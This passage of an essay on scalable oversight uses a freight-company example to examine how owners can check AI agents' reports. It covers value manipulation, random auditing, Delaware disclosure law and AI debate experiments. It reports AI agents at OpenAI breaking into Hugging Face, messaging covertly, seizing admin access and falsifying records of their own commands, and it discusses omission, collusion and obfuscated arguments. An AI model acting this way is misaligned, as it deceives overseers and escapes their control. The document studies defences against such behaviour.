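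Agents that will be judged by the program's output have a reason to influence it, so the owners might seal it off from them. That is possible for Christiano's procedure, because the simulated person thinks about what is good in general and could do so without hearing from the AI. The freight program has to judge a particular contract, and if it receives nothing from the agents, it may have no information about the trucks. The owners could seal off only half of the program by working out their general priorities without the agents and applying them to the facts later. That would protect V from the agents' influence, but someone would still have to supply F.

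### Fixing the values before the handover

The owners could protect V from the organization's influence by recording it before the agents take over. They could write down their aims, say how much income they would give up to prevent an accident, decide 50 invented cases and leave the document with a lawyer. The standard would then be E(V₀, F), and six years of punctuality figures would not affect it.

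The document would leave gaps, because the same preferences can come from different values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that one prominent way to make the notoriously imprecise term "human values" precise is to define values as preferences, but that definition would miss the difference. If the owners chose the more expensive contractor in 12 of the 50 cases, they may have been worried about safety or distrusted low bids. These explanations could lead to opposite verdicts on a cheap contractor with an excellent safety record. Somebody has to interpret the document when a new question comes up, and if the agents do it, their influence returns.

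Fixed values also prevent the owners from learning. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. If the chatbot keeps maximizing those preferences, it will encourage the same patterns, even if Charlie would later have questioned them. Similarly, an owner who attends a driver's funeral in the fourth year may start to care much more about rest hours. Her new concern did not come from the agents, but a baseline from before the handover would ignore it.

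Carroll and colleagues show that even agents serving fixed values can have a reason to influence people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best plan by those initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise return to his old self. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of result "reward lock-in". Freight agents bound to V₀ could have a similar reason to keep the owners from hearing anything that might lead them to amend it.

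The date also matters in the example of Bob. If the owners had relied on AI reports for years before they formally handed over control, V₀ would already contain the influence they wanted to exclude. With an earlier date, the agents are less likely to have shaped the values, but the values are more outdated. And if one of the owners has since sold her share, the company would serve the priorities of someone who no longer has the right to direct it.

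### Removing the organization's influence

Alternatively, the standard could use the values that the owners would have today if the agents had not influenced them. The concern for rest hours that an owner developed after the funeral would count, but her enthusiasm for punctuality might not.

It is hard to say what the owners would value without the agents' influence. They might have hired a human manager who loved punctuality even more, or run the company themselves and been worn down by angry customers. Each history would produce different values, and none of them would be free of influence. Choosing among the histories therefore partly means choosing which values to end up with.

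Subtraction can also remove too much. If the agents accurately reported that tired drivers had more accidents, and an owner came to care about drivers as a result, she would lose that concern along with her love of punctuality. To keep one and discard the other, the company has to distinguish insight from manipulation, which none of the tests so far does reliably. It also needs to know what the agents told the owners and why. The owners have the old reports, but they would have to rely on the agents to explain why the reports were written that way.

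A narrower, more practical fix is to tell the owners how they came to hold a particular value and ask whether they still endorse it. They might learn, for example, that the reports put punctuality first because early readers had responded well to it. If the owners then care less about punctuality, the company has good reason to leave it out of V. Their continued endorsement would prove less, since people tend to approve of how they came to hold their well-established values. The test also works only for influences that somebody has discovered.

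The company could try to remove the agents' motive instead. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids motivated value selection entirely. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter planning horizon can reduce some incentives to influence people but create others. Neither approach prevents accidental influence. The owners could come to love punctuality because an agent with no interest in their values happened to put the punctuality figure at the top of the page.

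The owners can also compare the verdicts they would reach under V₀ and V₆ instead of trusting one set of values. If they would reject the contract on the full facts under both, it doesn't matter much whether the agents corrupted their values in between. If they would accept it only under V₆, their acceptance depends on the change in values, and they should look into how that change came about before they count the contract as within direction. This is a small case of what Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity, where no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

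Requiring agreement everywhere would be too cautious. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI should do for people whose preferences change. Each either encourages undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that in many settings the only acceptable action is to do nothing. They remain cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. A freight company can't go long without maintenance. If owners with V₀ and V₆ disagree about the new contractor, even briefly extending the old contract is a choice that may suit one set of values better than the other.

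## Checking the organization's account through records, samples and disclosure law

Whatever values the owners choose, they still have to find out about the trucks, and so far nearly everything they know comes from the agents. To check what the agents tell them, they need an independent channel, a source of information that the organization does not write or select and cannot alter.

### What makes a channel independent

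A source can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. An outside accountant with no ties to the freight agents still relies on what they wrote if she works from the maintenance log. She could find a wrong total, but not a brake problem they had logged as a delay. Customers write their own reviews of the company, but if the agents forward a dozen of them, the agents have chosen which ones the owners see. A camera at the depot gate films every truck, but if the agents manage the server that stores the footage, they can delete a night's recording.

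Police reports on roadside brake checks would meet all the conditions if the police sent them straight to the owners. If the reports went to the agents first, the owners would not know whether they had received all of them.

An independent source can still be wrong or biased. The agents have no control over what the old contractor tells the owners, and he would gladly explain why his mechanics held trucks back, but he is about to lose the contract and may slant his account. His account is still useful because his reasons for slanting it differ from the agents'. If he and the agents report the same number of refusals, the owners learn much more than they do when the agents' summary matches the agents' own log.

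Some records help even if they aren't fully independent of the agents. Suppose every log entry goes to the owners' lawyer as soon as an agent writes it. The agents still choose the wording, such as "delay", but they can't change it after an accident. Anyone who later finds out what happened can compare it with what the agents claimed at the time.

### Checking facts at random

Suppose the owners ask the agents for a numbered list of the facts behind the maintenance proposal, each precise enough to check, such as the distance from the new workshop to the depot. The owners then draw 50 numbers at random and send an engineer to check those facts without using the logs. If all 50 are true, they vote. If she finds a false one, they put off the vote until somebody has explained the error and checked the rest.

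Suppose also that the list contains all 200 material facts and that the agents have misreported 3 of them. The chance that all 3 are among the 150 unchecked facts is

(150/200) × (149/199) × (148/198) ≈ 0.42,

so the engineer finds at least one with a probability of about 58%. Checking 100 facts raises this to about 88%. To reach 95% she would have to check 126, and she could be certain only after checking 198.

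If 10 facts were false, 50 random checks would miss them all about once in 20 tries. A sample with no errors therefore lets the owners rule out, with about 95% confidence, that more than 10 facts are false. But the brake figures could still be wrong, and a single false figure could reverse the owners' verdict. If only one fact is false, 50 checks have just a 25% chance of finding it. The owners would do better to have the engineer check every fact that could change their verdict by itself, and draw the sample from the rest.

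The sample has to be drawn after the list is written, because agents that knew which 50 facts the engineer would check could be careful with only those. The owners also have to keep checking. Passi and Singh point out that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and stop noticing failures. If the owners cut the number of checks to 10 after a run of clean samples, they would have only a 14% chance of finding any of 3 false facts.

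A random sample from a list can't include a fact that was left off it. If the agents left off the mechanics' refusals, the engineer could check every entry, find them all true and never learn about the brakes. Auditors therefore also start with things they find in the world and check whether the books record them. On randomly chosen mornings, the engineer could write down which trucks are standing in the yard, ask the mechanics why, and look for the same reasons in the log. This would reveal the missing refusals, but it works only for omissions that leave some trace where she looks.

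### Comparing two sources

Two people who search for material facts separately can estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose the engineer finds 40 facts about the new contractor, a former dispatcher finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, so together they have found 46 different facts. Biologists use similar arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, putting them back and counting the marked ones in the next catch.

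The engineer found 24 of the dispatcher's 30 facts, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all the facts there are, the total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50,

which leaves 4 that neither of them has found.

The calculation assumes that the engineer is no more likely to find a fact because the dispatcher found it too. This assumption fails when both rely on the same log. Suppose there are 100 material facts, but the agents logged only 50. The engineer notices 80% of the logged facts and the dispatcher 60%. She lists 40, he lists 30, and about 24 appear on both lists, just as before. The estimate is again 50, but together they have missed 54 facts instead of 4. Both situations produce the same counts, so to tell them apart the owners have to know where each person got the information.

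The estimate can also be too high. If the engineer writes "refusal to release a truck" and the dispatcher writes "late departure" for the same event, and nobody notices the match, the counted overlap shrinks. With only 20 recognized matches, the estimate rises to 60. The owners then search longer than they need to, whereas they may stop too soon if the estimate is too low.

Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing facts, not their content. An estimate of 60 would give the owners a good reason to postpone the vote, but an estimate of 4 would not be enough to justify approval, because one of the 4 might be the reason for the refusals.

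### What one omission proves

Suppose the engineer comes back with the nine refusals, and the owners agree that they would not have approved the contract had they known. That one discovery is enough to show that their approval wasn't informed, but no number of successful checks could show that it was, because checking every entry on a list doesn't show that the list is complete.

The omission is a reason to reopen the decision, and perhaps to suspend the contract in the meantime, but it doesn't prove that fully informed owners would refuse. The engineer might learn next that the mechanics had invented the worn brakes to bill for unnecessary repairs, and owners who knew both facts might approve the contract after all.

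The owners also need some limit on which omissions count. Every report leaves out many facts, and after a crash almost any fact about brakes looks decisive. The owners could reduce this hindsight bias by writing down, before they vote, what kinds of facts would change their minds.

### A vote that can protect the people who informed it

Courts have had to decide when an approval counts as informed. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, stockholders often vote on whether to sell their company. They are the principals, and they rely heavily on a disclosure document that the directors are responsible for. If some stockholders later sue the directors, a court has to decide how closely to examine the sale.

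The Delaware Supreme Court's *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015) concerned a company that mainly financed the buyouts of the investment firm KKR. A KKR affiliate managed the company's daily operations under a contract that the company could end only by paying a fee. KKR then bought the company with KKR shares, at 35% above the earlier market price. Some stockholders sued, arguing that KKR had already been a controlling stockholder before the purchase. The court disagreed because KKR owned less than 1% of the stock and had no right to appoint directors or veto the board's decisions.

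The deal involved no controlling stockholder, and a fully informed, uncoerced majority of the stockholders with no personal interest in it had voted to approve it. The court therefore applied the business judgment rule, under which judges generally do not second-guess a business decision, and upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit.

Directors can thus write the document that later protects them. But according to the headnotes printed with the opinion, they cannot rely on the vote if they failed to disclose troubling facts about their own behavior that would have been material to a voting stockholder. This gives directors a reason to be candid, because they can lose the protection over one serious omission. In practice, though, the stockholders who sue have to identify the omission.

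In Delaware law, "fully informed" means much less than knowing all of F. Courts there treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable stockholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not change anyone's vote, and one that would change only an unusual stockholder's vote may not qualify. The freight owners can use a more personal test because there are only three of them.

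### How omissions come to light

*Morrison v. Berry*, a 2018 Delaware Supreme Court case, concerned the private equity firm Apollo's purchase of The Fresh Market, a grocery chain, in a deal that let the chain's founder, Ray Berry, keep a stake. Elizabeth Morrison, a stockholder, used her right under Delaware law to inspect company records and obtained an email from Berry's lawyer. The email showed that Berry had already agreed to join Apollo if Apollo won the company, and that he might sell his shares if the board didn't pursue a sale. The directors had not fully disclosed this to stockholders.

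A lower court had dismissed Morrison's lawsuit because most stockholders had accepted Apollo's offer. The Supreme Court revived it because "partial and elliptical disclosures" cannot give directors the protection of the *Corwin* rule. The court decided only whether the case could continue, not whether the directors had broken their duties.

That email was not meant for stockholders or judges, so it was probably more candid than the disclosure document. But the company controlled the files it was in, and Morrison saw it only because the law gave her a right to inspect them.

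Delaware narrowed that right in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. The law largely limits stockholders to a list of formal documents, such as board minutes, materials prepared for the board and annual financial statements. To get other records, including most emails, they must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential. A stockholder in Morrison's position would probably find it harder to get the email today.

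The same statute makes some votes more powerful. Under earlier case law, a deal between a company and its controlling stockholder needed the approval of both independent directors and the other stockholders to qualify for the business judgment rule. Now either approval can protect such a deal, unless it takes the company private. The stockholders' vote must still be informed and uncoerced. Delaware law therefore relies more on informed votes than it did, while giving stockholders less access to the records that could show whether a vote was informed.

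A list like Delaware's would work badly for the freight company. The agents would draft the minutes and board materials knowing the owners would read them, and the list wouldn't cover the dispatching agent's messages about brakes. The owners would be safer with a right to read everything.

Another difficulty with copying the *Corwin* rule is that AI agents have no money to lose, whereas directors who hide something risk a lawsuit and possibly their own money. The owners could instead decide that any contract they approved based on a materially incomplete report ends automatically, but that would deter only agents that want the contract to last.

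### What OpenAI's staff learned, and from which records

In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People still run OpenAI, but they faced the owners' problem on a large scale. They had to find out what hundreds of agents had done, partly from records that the agents could reach. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI described how people learned of the agents' activity:

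| Date | Who | What they learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet without permission | The team's own observation |
| June 27 | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents in a security test were using a software server as a message board | An alert from a monitoring tool |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Somebody had gained administrator-level control of that server | An alert after the server failed, followed by an examination of the server |
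| July 16 | The public | An intruder had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own announcement |
| July 19 | OpenAI's incident responders | A test run was behaving unexpectedly inside OpenAI's research systems | Another monitoring alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They were probably investigating the same incident | Stolen credentials that both companies had identified |

On June 27, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, and over that day and the next it blocked the weaknesses it had found. But the incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and security tests resumed on July 7. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

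The two companies made the connection by comparing records. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Its records included a log of more than 17,000 events, according to The Record. OpenAI had neither written nor selected Hugging Face's evidence. The agents had entered parts of Hugging Face's systems, so they may have been able to reach some of that evidence. Still, the two companies are very unlikely to have found the same stolen credentials by coincidence.

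OpenAI's staff had earlier evidence of their own, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The June alert came 23 days before the companies connected their investigations. A channel helps principals only if the person who receives the news understands it and can act on it, so the retired mechanic who lives opposite the freight depot would do little good by phoning the dispatching agent.

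### What outside investigators could check

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000.

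OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. Almost all the evidence came from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents and their test. None covered whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled its own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

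The table of who learned what therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own account. Nobody asked the outsiders to check who saw the June alert or why the test continued. The row about the alert is believable because OpenAI had little reason to invent something embarrassing, but readers can't tell whether the table leaves out other rows.

The investigators could check much more about what the agents had done. They started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only 3 of those to a transcript. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced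 6. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

The investigators worked like the freight engineer who starts from trucks in the yard and looks for them in the log. Their result mattered because OpenAI had earlier chosen to proceed with the selected transcripts, on the grounds that a complete set would take much longer to assemble. OpenAI now ran a simple text search for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

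Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and attributed 6 more to an agent in the set, leaving 1 unexplained. If agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages, a sample with at most 1 unexplained message would occur less than 4% of the time. But some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

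The larger set also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of the records of their own commands. Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsifications. Those they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also thought it unlikely, though possible, that agents had deleted or edited important messages. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

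A random sample from the board could not include messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that agents had sent through the same server. The investigators found this estimate consistent with their own understanding but did not examine it carefully. Both the board and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the investigators would also have missed anything absent from both.

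The investigators also had to estimate when individual actions happened, because the transcripts lacked exact times. They based their estimates largely on moments when an agent had seen the correct time. To check the estimates, they chose 20 actions themselves and asked OpenAI when each had happened. The estimates were within a few minutes of the times OpenAI supplied.

### Access by invitation and access by right

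OpenAI had invited Wijk and colleagues to investigate. They acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter thought legislators should consider requiring this after sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

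METR has also called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations deploying agents set up audit rights in advance, including independent review and access to incident records.

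A legal right to audit could stop the company from choosing the dates, data and wording. The company would still keep the records, and a law that listed which ones auditors may see could have the same weakness as Delaware's list. If the right applied only after an incident, somebody would first have to notice the incident. In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

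Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company continuously, could investigate without waiting for an incident. One of them might have seen the June alert when it arrived and asked why the test was still running. They could also follow evidence from one set of records to another without negotiating access to each. But they would depend on the company for passwords and explanations, and after a year among its staff they might come to share its assumptions. They would be much more independent if the company could not dismiss them or stop them from reporting to a regulator.

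The freight owners can inspect the depot without an invitation because they own it. Before the agents take over, the owners can give an engineer the keys, the right to read any log and a contract that the agents cannot cancel. She could measure the brakes on many trucks in a day, but she could not read everything the agents write. The investigators at OpenAI had six days to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models whose agents had carried out the attack.

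## Using other AI systems to inform principals

The freight owners' engineer can't read every log, so the owners could have another AI system read them, as the investigators at OpenAI did. They could use a system that comes from a different developer and has no part in running the company, and ask it what the agents left out of the maintenance proposal.

The new system can read in an hour what would take the engineer years, but its answer is one more AI-written report that the owners can't check. If they believe it because it agrees with the agents, they have learned very little. If they ask a third system to choose between the two, they depend on AI both for the facts and for deciding who is right. Adding systems can therefore make the owners rely even more on AI to check AI. It helps only if the new systems provide information that the agents did not, or show the owners where to find it.

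### Two systems argue and a person decides

A single informant can leave things out, just as the agents can. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making two AI systems compete. They designed the method for training AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly, but it could also inform a decision. Both systems receive the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing what the other got wrong or left out.

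In their example, Alice and Bob advise someone on a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after the two recommendations might have chosen Bali without remembering the passport.

The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test. If this is true, each system does best by telling the truth. Both systems can give the same answer.

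Suppose the freight agents report that mechanics held back no trucks for safety reasons last year. A defending system supports the report and a challenging system disputes it. The defender has to give the number of refusals for each half of the year, here zero for both, and the challenger picks the half it believes is wrong. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After at most nine splits they are arguing about a single day, and an owner can phone the workshop to ask what happened that day. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle a dispute about how many primes lie below a very large number. One phone call would expose an omission from a year of records, provided that the challenger knew of at least one refusal.

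### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. The theorem concerns a polynomial-time judge, an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. Given a debate with optimal play, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The class includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. An amateur who cannot tell whether a champion's opening move was good can still count the score after two champions have finished the game.

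More recent theory concerns how much of the debate the judge has to examine. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of queries the judge makes to the transcript needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the size of the problem would then add only a fixed number of queries, which would help a great deal if three owners had only one afternoon to judge a debate.

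However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Its judge is an algorithm that never misapplies its rules, and the mathematician can choose that algorithm to suit the problem. The freight company cannot choose its owners this way. They get tired, favor some arguments for bad reasons and may already believe the false answer. Irving and colleagues discuss this last difficulty at length and suggest remedies such as training the judges or taking a majority vote.

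Another condition matters more for the circularity. When a question is too big to show to the judge, the debaters reveal small parts of it, and Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if those parts cannot be lies. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The honest challenger will win the argument about the trucks if it ends with a phone call to the mechanic, but will lose if it ends with an entry in the agents' log, because the owner will read "scheduling delay" there.

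Their own small experiment met this condition by design. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and each argued for a different digit by revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that could not see the rest. The programs could choose the pixels but not falsify them. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the dishonest one could change its digit during the game. The freight owners could copy the rule of committing in advance by making the agents write down their reasons before the agents learn what the challenger has found.

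### Arguments too tangled to refute

A debater can also win by making an argument too complicated for its opponent to refute. Suppose the agents back the new contractor with a risk model of 5,000 steps. The challenger is sure the conclusion is wrong, because the contractor's other fleets keep breaking down, but it can't find the faulty step. If the rules require it to name that step, it loses. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), it arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning it. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that finding the flaw would take an impractical amount of computation, even if both debaters know there is one.

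Their reply changes which system has to find the error. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only gives each smaller claim a probability. The prover must then choose a probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the agents' risk model contains a flaw that neither system can locate, the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout. The prover will be unable to show that any particular one is unreasonable, so the estimator wins.

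Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this procedure, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can always win, but only if it can break its claim into parts that it can solve and that form a stable argument. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

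Many correct arguments are not stable. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If the estimator puts each step at 99% instead, the conclusion's estimated probability falls to about 37%. The procedure rejects such an argument even when it is correct, because it can't distinguish correct arguments of this form from false ones. The freight owners would therefore keep the old contractor even when a correct but unstable calculation favored the new one. That may be the safer mistake, unless the old contractor is the dangerous one.

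An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition. Even with this correction, the owners would have to trust that the systems play as the theorem requires.

### Experiments with judges who know less

Researchers have tested debate mostly by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. In the best-known experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Some judges instead talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with neither.

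Whenever a debater or adviser quoted the story, a program compared the quotation with the original text and marked it as verified if the words matched. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations. This gave them an independent channel for checking the wording, since the debaters could not alter the story or the program. But debaters and advisers still chose which words to quote, so a lone adviser could leave out an awkward passage. In a debate, the opponent could quote it.

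The headline figures cannot show how much of the gain came from the checked quotations. The lone adviser could also use them, so the 18-point gain from no help to one adviser reflects both its arguments and its verified quotes. Adding an opponent raised the result by another 10 points, but it also added the opponent's quotes. Separating the effects would require comparing debates with and without the quotation check.

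Results from other settings suggest that much of the benefit comes from access to the hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used similar verified quotations for judges who had not read an article. But when the judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer directly, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that most positive findings come from experiments that hide the reference material from the judge.

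Hearing two AIs debate can help a judge more than hearing a single AI adviser, even when the adviser has equally good sources. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. The debaters and the single adviser all had reference sources and cited them. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points, while a single adviser lowered it slightly. Accuracy fell most when the adviser argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, and only 49.3% of those judges were still right afterward.

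Carro and colleagues hid no text. They chose scientific developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life, and used a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, for the debaters. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Their results and those of the other two experiments with human judges were as follows:

| Experiment | What the debaters had | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
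| Khan and colleagues | The story, with checked quotations | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Greater general ability | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

(The 60% is the accuracy of judges who saw only the question. The other starting figures are the judges' own answers before they heard any AI.)

The gain of 16 points in the last row is statistically significant and did not depend on a hidden text. But the judges started below 50% on questions with two possible answers, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only made them doubt their beliefs and guess. The final accuracy of 57.6% would be a weak basis for signing a maintenance contract. Groups did somewhat better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5% when Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate verdicts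 by vote. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing. The three freight owners might therefore do best to each read a debate alone and vote before they talk.

### How a debater can win without the facts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone can change a verdict. They had AI systems write debates about detective stories with known culprits, and told both sides to stick to the facts of the story. In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical device, such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. The 369 human judges had not read the stories. The devices moved their verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

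The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated versions that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some of that difference may come from the stories, because there were only four and the speaking order was fixed within each.

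Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. The researchers did not assign anyone to focus on physical evidence, so the gap may only reflect that better judges notice it. The result still fits the freight case, where an owner who asks to see the brake pads relies less on either system's eloquence.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes that idea further. It describes a procedure in which a person accepts an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim will pass. If that limit is one in five and the checks are independent, a false claim passes three of them less than 1% of the time. The AI's persuasiveness no longer affects whether the person accepts the claim, but somebody has to design checks with a known error rate, and a check against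 the agents' own log would not have one.

The systems might also fail to oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how debate performs as models grow more capable, acknowledges that its simple form of debate assumes both sides will argue in earnest. If the freight agents supply the challenger, it could raise a few harmless objections and concede, so the owners should choose and instruct the challenger themselves.

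Cooperation can work better than debate when the systems are honest. Jiang and colleagues had two AI systems look for the exact point where they disagreed and let either change its position. On expert-level questions, a weaker AI judge reached 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the systems generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They also describe an "agreement trap", in which both systems settle on the wrong answer and the judge has little reason to question it because they agree.

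### When an AI is the judge

If the owners have no time to read debates, they may ask another AI to judge them, but the results so far are uneven. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% when nobody had given it a prior belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges and added a critic to challenge the stronger model's answer. The critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

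Longer exchanges may compensate for a poor judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train a model, found that a weakened judge nearly matched the results of a standard one when the debate included one extra turn for rebuttal. In preliminary tests, the extra turn had no apparent benefit with the standard judge.

These experimenters knew the right answers, so they could tell which judges debate had helped. The freight owners would not know whether their own AI judge resembled GPT-5.2 or Gemma. They could find out by testing it on past decisions whose facts have since become known. If they trust the judge without this test, they face the same epistemic circularity as before, but involving more AI systems.

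### When two informants miss the same fact

Suppose two informants each leave out 10% of the material facts. If their omissions are independent, both leave out the same fact 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, or 2 facts in 200. If the omissions correlate, the chance that both miss a given fact is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance that each informant misses it and *ρ* is the correlation. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%, or 11 facts in 200. An owner who discovers that one informant missed the worn brakes should then put the chance that the other missed them too at 55%, instead of 10%.

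AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the similarity expected from their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, as do models with the same developer or architecture. Better informants may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less useful as checks on one another.

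Choosing an informant from a different developer may not help much among the best models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, and found that the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for models within Google's Gemini family. Six leading models together provided about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five openly available models, which made different mistakes, raised this to 3.8. If omissions from reports also correlated at 0.42, two informants who each missed 10% of the facts would miss nearly 5% of the facts in common.

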